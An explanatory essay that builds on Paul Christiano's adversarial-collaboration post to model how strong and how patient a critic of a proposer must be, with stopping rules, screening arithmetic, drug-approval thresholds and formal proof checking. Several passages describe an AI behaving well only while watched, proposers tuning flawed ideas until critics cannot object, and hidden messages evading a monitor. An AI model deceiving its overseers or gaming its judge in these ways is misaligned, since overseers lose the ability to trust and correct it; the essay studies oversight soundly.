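# How much stronger a critic must be than a proposer, and how long it should deliberate

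## The question and its terms

Many organisations have some people propose ideas and others look for faults in them. A journal sends a manuscript to referees, and a software company has a second engineer read new code before it ships. Researchers in AI safety have an extra reason to care about this arrangement, because they expect AI systems to produce plans and designs that people cannot easily check. One possible remedy is to have a second system look for faults.

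The proposer puts forward an idea and wants it accepted. The critic looks for flaws in the idea, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In simple cases the critic and the judge are the same party, as when an editor rejects a manuscript without consulting a referee. The open question is how much stronger the critic must be than the proposer, and how long it should work before the judge decides.

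Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want from them), gave a short answer in *Adversarial collaboration*, a post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which first ran on the website Medium. The copy on the wiki Arbital is undated, but Christiano had most likely written the post by 2 February 2016, when he last edited an index page for the blog that lists it. In the post, each of the two sides is trying to win, whereas the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the same name for a way of settling scientific disputes in which two researchers with competing hypotheses run a joint study, as described in the wiki entry *adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*.

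### The employer and the two teams

Christiano imagines an employer who has hired people much smarter than himself. Some of their work is easy to buy. For example, if the employer wants a good layout for the components on a chip, he can collect layouts, test them and pay by results. He doesn't have to understand why a layout is good, because he can measure how good it is.

Now suppose he wants them to design an AI that is smarter than any of them and will act on its own. He can build whatever they propose and try it out in many environments. But an AI that shared the employees' values instead of his would have every reason to behave well while he was watching, since good behaviour earns its makers their reward. He couldn't tell it apart from an AI that shared his values, so he cannot grade the employees' work even after testing it.

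The employer might then decide to pay only for proposals that he understands and that look clearly good to him. This policy has some merit, since people can often recognise a good idea that they could not have had. But it rewards employees for convincing him, so soundness matters to them only as far as it helps them do that. This can go wrong even if nobody tells an outright lie. An employee who drafts ten versions and hands in the one that was best received in rehearsal is selecting for quality, but also for whatever the employer tends to overlook. Christiano worried that most compelling ideas might not be good, and he expected the problem to get worse as ideas became more complicated and subtle faults more likely.

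The employer could raise his standards until anything that met them had to be good. Christiano thought that this might take so much vigilance that it would be harder than inventing the idea himself. He gave no argument for this, but one is that an employer who designs something himself can choose a version that is simple to reason about, while to check someone else's design he has to work through the version they chose, which in this case they chose to be convincing.

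So Christiano's employer hires two groups. Team A has the goal of producing an idea that he thinks is good, and team B has the goal of convincing him that it isn't. Team A is the proposer, team B the critic and the employer the judge. (Christiano credits parts of the scheme to discussions with Katja Grace, and says openly that the whole story is a metaphor for controlling AI.) About the strength of team B he makes three claims, in a few lines:

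1. Ideally team B would be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to deliberate.
2. How much smarter depends on what it costs to take longer, compared with what it costs to accept a bad idea.
3. If an idea is good enough, one might hope that "it will look good no matter how smart team B is".

Christiano presents these as conjectures and offers no model or numbers. He ends by saying that an employer who really faced the problem would hopefully spend more time on it than he had.

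The second claim also has a gap. The question is how much smarter the critic should be, but the answer is about how much time is worth, and a smarter critic may well be a faster one. The answer fits the question only where extra ability means more delay, for instance because the best critic is busy until next month or because a stronger AI model takes longer to run on each idea. Where extra ability is easy to get and adds no delay, the trade-off Christiano describes puts no limit on how smart team B should be, and any limit has to come from something else.

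### Four advantages a critic can have

In Christiano's post, "stronger" covers at least four things: ability, knowledge, time, and access to the proposer's reasoning. These are worth distinguishing because a critic can have any one without the others.

Ability is skill at the task, and it is the only one of the four that "capability gap" refers to here. The capability gap is the critic's ability minus the proposer's on a stated scale. For example, a chess player rated 2400 who checks the analysis of a player rated 2200 has a gap of plus 200. The gap is negative when the critic is weaker, as the employer is whenever he has to do the criticising himself. Knowledge is what the critic has learned about the subject. A brilliant physicist who has never heard of a certain drug interaction won't object to the prescription, however long she studies it. Deliberation time is the hours or computation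 used for checking before the decision.

Christiano separates these in another post, *Human arguments and AI control*, where he suggests studying the problem with people. A lay user has to get a good decision from experts who care about neither the user nor the truth, in a field full of unfamiliar concepts, and can influence them only through their pay. In one simple scheme, the user asks one expert for a recommendation, asks a second to argue against it, and rewards whichever is more persuasive. The user has less knowledge, time and ability than the experts. Christiano notes that experts with plenty of time are much more capable than laypeople with little. This matters for interpreting evidence, because if an experimenter gives the critic both a better model and more time, either could explain a higher detection rate (the share of flawed ideas that are caught).

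In the same post, Christiano guesses that the size of the gap may matter less than how alien an AI's way of thinking is to the person judging it. If he is right, a single scale of ability leaves out something important, because two critics with the same score could differ a lot in how well they follow a particular proposer's reasoning.

The critic's most easily forgotten advantage is being able to see the proposer's reasoning. Christiano wanted team B to eavesdrop on as much of team A's thinking as possible, because that would make it very hard for team A to mislead on purpose. He added that if the teams were machines, they might literally share a mental state.

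Another Arbital page, *Informed oversight*, gives an example of why superior ability may not make up for being unable to see the proposer's full work. The proposer solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many possible solutions but hands over only some of the cells, and the critic has to say whether those cells belong to any complete solution. The critic is the better solver and can produce its own solutions, but most of them disagree with the cells it was given, so they don't settle whether those cells can be completed. If it could see the proposer's full grid, it could check the answer quickly.

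The full grid is an example of a certificate, which is extra material supplied with an idea that lets a simple procedure confirm the idea is correct. A proposer who has a certificate can give it to the critic, who then doesn't need to see the proposer's reasoning.

*Informed oversight* also describes a case with no such solution. The proposer produces pictures of cats, and the critic wants pictures with no message hidden in the data. Revealing a hidden message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no comparably short proof that a picture is clean. Watching how the proposer made the picture would help, but the critic would then have to understand something about how the proposer works internally, which is a research problem for an AI system.

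### The two errors, and what a pass is worth

A judge can err by accepting a flawed idea (false acceptance) or rejecting a sound one (false rejection). In his second claim, Christiano weighs false acceptance against delay but leaves out false rejection. He addresses it later in the post, where he concedes that convincing someone an idea is flawed may be too easy.

The harm from false rejection is easy to underrate because nothing visibly breaks. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a particular way and justifies it with an argument about physics that the person in charge can't understand. That person can approve the plan and see what happens, or can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done. Approving the plan and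 seeing what happens may be tolerable for an accelerator, but it may not be for the employer's autonomous AI, because by the time he learns of the mistake he may be unable to correct it.

How much, then, should the judge trust an idea that has passed? That depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of sound ideas among those the proposer submits, *T* the rate at which the judge accepts sound ideas, and *F* the rate at which the judge accepts flawed ones. The detection rate is then 1 − *F*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted idea is sound is

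P(sound | accepted) = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose 30 per cent of ideas are sound, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the judge accepts 270 of the 300 sound ones and 35 of the 700 flawed ones. An accepted idea is therefore sound with probability 270/305, or about 0.89.

A cleverer proposer might get flawed ideas past the judge 60 per cent of the time. The same 270 sound ideas would pass, but so would 420 flawed ones, and the share of accepted ideas that are sound would drop to 270/690, or about 0.39. The judge would then be wrong about most accepted ideas instead of right about most of them, which is what Christiano feared. The total harm from false acceptances would rise twelvefold, while false rejections would stay at 30.

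That example holds *p* fixed, but a cleverer proposer may also have more good ideas. The improvement would have to be very large to make up for the less reliable checking. With *F* at 0.6, about 84 per cent of the ideas submitted would have to be sound, up from 30, for a passed idea to again have a 0.89 probability of being sound.

The arithmetic also gives some support to the remark about vigilance. To be 99 per cent sure of an accepted idea, with *p* and *T* as before, the employer has to accept fewer than 4 in every 1,000 flawed ideas. Stricter standards usually reject some sound ideas too, so *T* would probably fall, and *F* would then have to be lower still. The tests of the autonomous AI are at the opposite extreme, because a well-behaved impostor passes them as often as the real thing. *T* then equals *F*, the formula returns *p*, and the employer learns nothing from the tests.

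When the critic and the judge are different parties, *F* has two components, because the critic has to find the flaw and then convince the judge of it. Suppose team B finds 99 per cent of flaws but can explain only 60 per cent of those in a way the employer accepts. The detection rate is then about 0.59, and roughly four flawed ideas in ten still pass. A smarter team B can hardly improve on the 99 per cent, and whether it could improve on the 60 per cent depends on how well it explains flaws and how much the employer can follow. A team B that argues better may also talk the employer out of sound ideas, which lowers *T*.

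### Two readings of the third claim

Christiano's hope that a good enough idea looks good to any critic can be read in two ways, which have opposite implications for the employer.

On one reading, it is the claim that a sound idea will pass however strong the critic is, because there is no serious flaw to find. In the notation above, *T* stays high as the critic improves. This is what Christiano meant, and it could be false. A very able critic may always find some respect in which a plan falls short of the best possible one, or may talk the judge out of a plan with nothing wrong with it. Christiano suggests remedies for that, such as requiring team B to find significant flaws. Even if the claim is true, though, the employer can't conclude from it that an idea that has passed is sound, which is what he wants to know.

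The other reading concerns flawed ideas. A proposer who keeps revising a flawed idea until no available critic objects has also produced something that looks good to all of those critics, from the weakest to the strongest. In this case *F* has risen. A stronger critic that nobody has built or hired yet might see the flaw at once. Christiano said he would be slightly less comfortable with a plan that team A had engineered so that team B couldn't explain its problems.

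Judge exploitation here means that a proposer under pressure to be accepted gets a larger share of its ideas accepted without a matching rise in their quality. The employer can't detect this by counting acceptances. In the example, the cleverer proposer got 69 per cent of its ideas accepted, up from about 30, but only 30 per cent of its ideas were sound. An honest proposer facing the original critic, with *F* still at 0.05, would reach the same 69 per cent if about 75 per cent of its ideas were sound. An accepted idea is sound with probability 0.98 if it came from the honest proposer and 0.39 if it came from the cleverer one. To tell the two proposers apart, the employer needs an independent way to find out which accepted ideas were flawed.

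## When further checking stops being worth its cost

Christiano's second claim is about the tradeoff between taking longer and accepting a bad idea, which a small model can quantify. The model has one idea and one critic, who is also the judge. The idea is flawed with probability *q*, which is one minus the share of sound ideas in the earlier formula. If there is a flaw, the critic finds it at a constant rate of λ per day, so the chance of finding it the next day is the same after a month without success as on the first day. Each day of checking costs *c*, which covers the critic's fee and the loss from waiting. Accepting a flawed idea causes a loss of *B*.

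If the critic finds a flaw, the judge rejects the idea and the checking ends. We assume for now that the critic never raises a false alarm, so a sound idea always passes and the only decision is when to stop checking.

### The stopping rule

A flawed idea survives *t* days of checking with probability e^(−λ*t*), while a sound idea always survives. By Bayes' rule, after *t* days in which the critic finds nothing,

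odds of a flaw = (*q*/(1 − *q*)) · e^(−λ*t*).

Let *r* be the probability of a flaw at that point. Another day of checking costs *c*. It uncovers a flaw with probability of about λ*r*, and this saves *B*, so the day is worth λ*rB*. Checking should continue while λ*rB* is greater than *c*, which means while *r* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *c*/(λ*B*).

Setting *r* equal to *p*\* and solving for the time gives

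*t*\* = (1/λ) ln[(*q*/(1 − *q*)) · ((1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*)].

Looking one day ahead is enough to decide whether to keep checking. *r* only falls as the critic keeps finding nothing, so once a day of checking isn't worthwhile, no later day will be.

Suppose that *q* is 0.2, λ is 0.1, *c* is 2 and *B* is 1,000, with money in thousands of dollars. The threshold is 2/(0.1 × 1,000), or 2 per cent. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 4 and must fall to 1 to 49. That is a factor of 12.25, which takes 10 × ln 12.25, or about 25 days. A critic who follows the rule catches about 92 per cent of flawed ideas. Checking and missed flaws together cost about $60,000 per idea on average, whereas accepting every idea unread would cost $200,000.

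Here is the same calculation for critics of different ability, with everything else unchanged:

| Chance per day of finding an existing flaw (λ) | Risk at which to stop (*p*\*) | Days of checking if nothing turns up (*t*\*) | Average total cost per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 16 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 25 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 36 | 97 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 41 | 165 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0 | 200 |

A critic twice as fast as the one in the example finishes nine days earlier and leaves half as much risk. The slower critic could also reduce the risk to 1 per cent, but it would need 32 days, and the last seven wouldn't be worth their cost.

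Weaker critics should take longer, but only up to a point. At a rate of 0.01, the critic is so unlikely to find anything that even the first day of checking isn't worthwhile. In general, a critic is worth using only if λ is greater than *c*/(*qB*). This condition sets a kind of minimum strength for the critic. The capability gap doesn't appear in it directly, but a cleverer proposer can lower *q* by making fewer mistakes and λ by making mistakes that are harder to find.

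### Paying for ability or for time

The average total cost depends on *c* and λ only through their ratio, so an employer can accept up to twice the daily cost for a critic who finds flaws twice as fast. But part of the daily cost is the loss from delay, which doesn't rise with a better critic. Suppose the daily cost is 2, made up of 1.5 for delay and 0.5 for the critic's fee. With a critic who is twice as fast, the daily cost can rise to 4. Delay still accounts for 1.5, so the fee can rise to 2.5, five times the old one. If waiting cost nothing, the fee could only double. Expensive delay is therefore a reason to pay for a better critic, as Christiano thought, and also a reason to accept more risk, because it raises *p*\*.

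Review time grows slowly with the stakes. If *B* rises tenfold to 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.2 per cent, but the review lengthens only from 25 days to 48. Each day without a find cuts the odds of a flaw by the same proportion, so cutting them tenfold takes about 23 days wherever they start. With *B* at a million, a thousand times the original stakes, the critic should search for 94 days. The critic that is twice as fast needs 28 days when *B* is 10,000, about as long as the slower one needs when *B* is 1,000.

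This logarithmic growth depends on all flaws being equally easy to find. If the detection rate instead varies from flaw to flaw, following an exponential distribution with the same mean of 0.1, the critic finds the easy flaws early and is left with the hard ones. A flawed idea then survives *t* days with probability 1/(1 + 0.1*t*). At the original stakes the best review still takes about 24 days, but it leaves a risk of nearly 7 per cent. Time now grows roughly with the square root of the stakes, so the best review takes 101 days when the stakes are ten times higher and about three years when they are a thousand times higher. Experiments that vary the time and number of checks can help show which curve is closer to real critics.

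### The same rule for releasing software

Software engineers have had a very similar formula since 1980. Okumoto and Goel wanted to know when to stop testing a program and release it. They assumed, as Rinsaka and Dohi, in *Discrete Optimal Testing/Maintenance Policy in a Software Development Project*, explain, that testers discover faults in a random process whose rate declines exponentially. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the resulting rule. Let *a* be the expected number of faults that endless testing would find, *b* the rate at which testers find each one, *c*₁ the cost of fixing a fault before release, *c*₂ the higher cost of fixing it afterwards, and *c*₃ the cost of testing per unit of time. The best release time is

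*t*\* = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃).

As before, testing should continue until the faults expected from another day would save less than the day costs. But a program has many faults, so the testers can estimate *a* and *b* from the ones they have already found. A critic looking for a single flaw in a single idea can't do this, because until it finds the flaw, it has observed only that it hasn't found one.

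The rule can perform badly even when there is data on many faults. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried it on a record of 397 faults from a real project, with illustrative costs of $100 for a fault fixed before release, $15,000 for one fixed afterwards and $20 per unit of testing time. They refitted the model every 500 time units, as a manager would have to. Releasing the first time the rule was met, at 30,500 time units, would have cost $2.32 million, about 21 per cent more than the best possible decision. The best release time was 79,397 time units, which nobody could have known without the complete record. Waiting until the rule had been met for 20 periods in a row cut the excess cost to about 5 per cent, and waiting for 42 nearly removed it.

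This is one dataset, the calculation assumes that the program had no faults beyond the 397, and the number 42 comes from hindsight. Still, the direction of the error is worrying. As in the previous example, the later faults may be harder to find, in which case a model that treats all faults alike will predict that few are left when there is a lull in discoveries.

### Flaws the critic can never find

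Now suppose that this critic cannot find a tenth of all flaws, perhaps because it lacks some relevant knowledge. Out of 100 ideas, 2 have a flaw it cannot find, 18 have a flaw it can find, and 80 are sound. With unlimited time, the critic would remove the 18 and pass the other 82, of which 2 are flawed. The chance that an accepted idea is flawed can therefore never fall below 2/82, or 2.4 per cent.

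The stopping rule still applies, but the critic should now compare *p*\* with the probability of a flaw that it could find. It stops after about 24 days, when the total risk is 4.4 per cent. If the judge overlooked the flaws that the critic cannot find and asked it to continue until the total risk was 2 per cent, the critic would never finish. Raising the stakes tenfold adds 23 days and lowers the total risk to 2.6 per cent, whereas the simple formula gives 0.2 per cent.

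A different critic would help, even if it is no stronger overall, as long as it can find flaws the first one can't. Those flaws lead to an average loss of 0.02 × *B* per idea submitted, which is 20 at the original stakes and 200 at the higher ones. A second critic that could find all of them would be worth at most roughly that much per idea.

Adding more critics of the same kind runs into the same limit. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, proves this for a family of critics with a shared blind spot, meaning flaws that all of them miss for the same reason. Let *k* be the share of flaws in the blind spot, and suppose that each critic independently catches a share *s* of the rest. If every flaw they catch leads to a repair or a rejection, *m* critics leave uncaught flaws in a share

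*q*[*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *s*)^*m*]

of all the ideas submitted. With *q* at 0.2, *k* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.5, it takes five critics to get below 3 per cent and eight to get below 2.1 per cent, and no number of critics gets to 2 per cent. False alarms accumulate in the meantime. If each critic wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound ideas, and one objection is enough, then eight critics object to about a third of them. Gutiérrez concludes that the only way past the limit is to shrink the blind spot with something new, such as other evidence, human expertise, independent training data or formal checks.

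### When to reject an idea unread

So far the judge has accepted every idea that survived the review, but some ideas aren't worth reviewing. Let *V* be the value of a sound idea. Rejecting an idea unread has no cost and no gain. Reviewing it gains *V* with probability 1 − *q*, at the average total cost in the table. In the main example the average gain is 0.8*V* and the cost is 60, so the judge should reject the idea unread if *V* is below about 75.

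A bad record makes this much more likely. If nine in ten of a proposer's ideas are flawed, reviewing one costs about 32 on average, because most reviews find a flaw early and stop. But the expected gain is only 0.1*V*, so a review is worthwhile only if *V* is above about 320. An employer who values a sound idea at 200 should therefore read proposals from someone who is wrong one time in five and discard those from someone who is wrong nine times in ten, even though some of the discarded ideas are good.

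If *q* is already below *p*\*, even the first day of checking isn't worthwhile, and the critic should accept the idea unread. An idea with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw falls in this group as long as *V* is more than about 10. In this model, the critic never spends two weeks on an idea, finds nothing and then rejects it. Each day without finding a flaw makes the idea look better, so if it was worth starting to check, the critic has no reason to reject it later.

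Invisible flaws affect whether an idea is worth reviewing more than they affect how long the review should be. When *B* is 10,000 and the critic can find every flaw, an idea is worth reviewing if *V* is above about 120. If a tenth of flaws are invisible, *V* has to be above about 370. With *B* at a million, the invisible flaws alone cause a loss of 20,000 per idea, and *V* has to be above 25,000. As *B* rises, the review gets longer only slowly, but the loss from invisible flaws rises in proportion to *B*. So Christiano's employer, who is considering an AI that will act on its own, can't substitute a long review for confidence that team B could have found the flaw. Without that confidence, he should consider only extremely valuable plans.

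### Critics who raise false alarms

Real critics object to sound ideas as well as flawed ones, so one objection shouldn't always settle the matter. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented a method for weighing such noisy evidence, the sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for quality control in manufacturing. After each observation, the tester divides its probability if the item is flawed by its probability if the item is sound, and multiplies the result into a running product. If the product rises above an upper limit, the tester rejects the item, and if it falls below a lower limit, the tester accepts it. Otherwise the tester takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the item is flawed or sound.

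The stopping rule above is a special case. Each day without finding a flaw multiplies the product by e^(−λ), and the lower limit in the main example is 1/12.25. Finding a flaw makes the product infinite, because in that model nobody finds a flaw in a sound idea.

Suppose reviewers can raise false alarms. Several independent reviewers each approve 90 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones, and a fifth of ideas are bad. One approval lowers the chance that an idea is bad from 20 per cent to 5.3 per cent, and a second lowers it to 1.2 per cent. If the first reviewer instead objects, the chance rises to 67 per cent, which still leaves a one in three chance that the idea is good. If the judge wants the risk below 2 per cent, an idea with one objection needs four approvals, and Wald's test would allow the reviews needed to get them.

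Most organisations use simpler arrangements. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two of them, on the assumption that everyone who evaluates a project makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so the screens are in series. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one unit turns down can go to another, and it needs only one approval, so the screens are in parallel. The reviewers just described give these results:

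| Arrangement | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90% | 20% |
| Two screens in series | 81% | 4% |
| Two screens in parallel | 99% | 36% |

If 200 of 1,000 ideas are bad, adding a second screen in series stops 32 more bad ideas but loses 72 more good ones, while adding it in parallel has the opposite effect. Ignoring the cost of the screening, series is better when a false acceptance costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false rejection, and parallel is better below that ratio. If 700 of the 1,000 ideas are bad, the threshold falls to about 0.24, so series is almost always better.

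Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cost of evaluation and derived the best number of screens. Suppose that each evaluation costs 10, a good idea is worth 300 and a fifth of ideas are bad. The best number of screens in series is then two if accepting a bad idea costs 1,000, three if it costs 10,000 and five if it costs 100,000. Here too the amount of checking rises much more slowly than the stakes, but now the extra screens also reject good ideas, and only 59 per cent of those get through all five. A hierarchy is the slowest arrangement because each level waits for the one below. A committee whose members all evaluate the project at once is the fastest, but it needs the most evaluations.

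Their results also imply that better critics should sometimes apply a less strict rule. When the members of a committee are equally likely to make either error, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as their judgement improves. A committee that sees mostly bad projects should then demand less agreement than before, because it can let more good ones through without accepting too many bad ones.

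These figures assume that the screens make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that half of the bad ideas that pass a screen have a flaw that every screen would miss. Each screen still passes 20 per cent of bad ideas, but two in series pass 11 per cent instead of 4, and adding more screens cannot bring this below 10 per cent. Even when mistakes are independent, Sah (1991) remarks, building a perfectly reliable system out of unreliable parts takes an infinite number of parts, and therefore has an infinite economic cost.

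### Drug approval, with both errors priced

Drug regulators face the same choice, and there is enough data on disease to estimate roughly how much harm comes from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects a trial to have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of a positive result if the drug doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, it was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual standard.

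*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of this work, weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug, which exposes every patient to its side effects, against the harm of rejecting an effective one, which leaves every patient with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both from public statistics on death and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm from side effects was 0.07 per patient for every drug, while the harm from going without treatment ranged from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. The model also includes the harm from delay, because a larger trial keeps an effective drug from patients for longer. In the model, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4 per cent as much harm as rejecting an effective drug altogether.

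They then computed the best trial size and the best threshold together for 25 leading causes of death. Some of the results from 2015 are:

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
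| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 per cent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated how common and how severe a disease would have to be for a conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effective drug to be right. It would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any disease on their list.

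For pancreatic cancer, the review should be shorter and more lenient, because the high stakes are in false rejection and delay. The stopping rule calls for a longer review when stakes are higher, but whether that applies depends on which error does more harm.

The size of the recommended change depends heavily on the assumptions, probably most of all on the assumption that half of the drugs tested are effective. If so, about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved at the 27.9 per cent threshold would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, the same model, with the trial kept at 1,027 patients per group, would put the threshold near 9 per cent. That is still well above 2.5 per cent, so the conclusion holds in a weaker form. Using one value for the harm from side effects is also crude, since a drug for pancreatic cancer may be far more toxic than one for diabetes.

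Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) have since applied Lo's method to heart failure devices in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, leaves room for this approach, though it isn't a reply to these papers. It keeps 2.5 per cent as the usual error rate for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials it lists several ways of defining success, including a rule that minimises the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and failing to approve effective ones. The first option listed is to match the usual error rate, and a statistics blogger found that order discouraging in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

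### Where the inputs come from

A stopping rule is only as reliable as the critic's estimate of its own ability. In search theory, the mathematics of looking for a target in an unknown place, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan* (2026) distinguishes the searcher's estimated probability of finding the target from the true probability. A search plan is usually called optimal if it maximises the estimated probability at every moment.

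A critic that overestimates its rate of finding flaws will stop too early. Suppose the critic in the main example believes its rate is 0.1 when it is really 0.05. It stops after 25 days, thinking the risk is 2 per cent when it is really 6.7 per cent. It should have continued for another 11 days. It would have had no sign of its mistake during the review, because it would expect to find nothing in 25 days if the idea were sound. An employer could plant known flaws and time how long the critic takes to find them, but this measures the rate only for flaws like the planted ones, which can't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

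The critic doesn't always have to know what it is looking for. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) considers searches in which the target may be absent, and proves that if it is present, a tester who doesn't know what signal it gives off can find it as efficiently as one who does, in the limit of very low error rates. The proof requires the target's signal to differ from the background, so it doesn't cover flaws in the critic's blind spot, which look to the critic exactly like sound work.

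The harm from accepting a flawed idea, *B*, may be even harder to estimate. Montazerhodjat and Lo had national statistics on death and disability, but Christiano's employer has no comparable data for an AI that has never existed before. If he only wants to know how long to check, an error in *B* may not matter much, since with a constant λ of 0.1 a tenfold error changes the answer by about 23 days. It matters much more when he is deciding whether to consider the idea at all, because the harm from invisible flaws is proportional to *B*.

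The model also treats *q* and λ as fixed, as they might be for a disease or a program. But a proposer who knows the critic will stop after 25 days has a reason to submit ideas whose flaws take longer to find, which makes λ depend on the stopping rule.

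## When a weaker checker is enough and when a stronger one still fails

The stopping rule took λ, the rate at which the critic finds a flaw, as given. But λ depends heavily on the kind of problem and on what the proposer provides with the idea. For some problems a very weak critic can find any flaw almost immediately, and for others a critic far stronger than the proposer has almost no chance of finding one.

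### Answers that come with a certificate

A simple program can catch every wrong answer to a factoring problem, even if the proposer is the best mathematician alive. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Someone who tries the primes in order has to do 23 divisions before one of them, 83, goes in exactly. If a proposer offers 83 and 97, the critic can check them with a single multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where checking the factors takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible.

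The two factors are a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) If P and NP are different, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then for some questions it is harder to find a certificate than to check one. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

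NP is a favourable sample, though, because it includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. Its definition also guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but for very large grids nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that a puzzle has none.

### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can also be a certificate, if its author writes it out in enough detail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking the proof takes no insight into why it works. For example, if line 12 reads "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" and line 15 reads "*n* is even",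 then line 16 may read "*n*² is even".

In Lean, a widely used system for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each proof, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. People who rely on a Lean proof have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof.

A proof from November 2026 shows how far a weaker checker can go. The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had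 not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it. In 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

The second result settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns Hilbert spaces, infinite-dimensional spaces with lengths and angles like those of ordinary space. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found, with a Lean proof that it works.

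Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes what an outsider can do with such a release. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran three separately written checkers on it, and all three accepted it. They also expanded the definitions in the formal statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had published counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a proof with a looser definition could have been valid but only established a known result. The auditors then deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, and Lean rejected the altered version. None of this required them to know how to find a counterexample. The result also refutes two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, that claimed to prove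 the opposite.

### What a checker leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, which may not be the statement that people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would be wrong in about 13 per cent of cases, and a stronger checker wouldn't prevent that mistake.

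It helps to fix the statement before the proof arrives. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Lean's standard library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on the proposer's version. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, and nobody can yet say why it works. But Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had seen.

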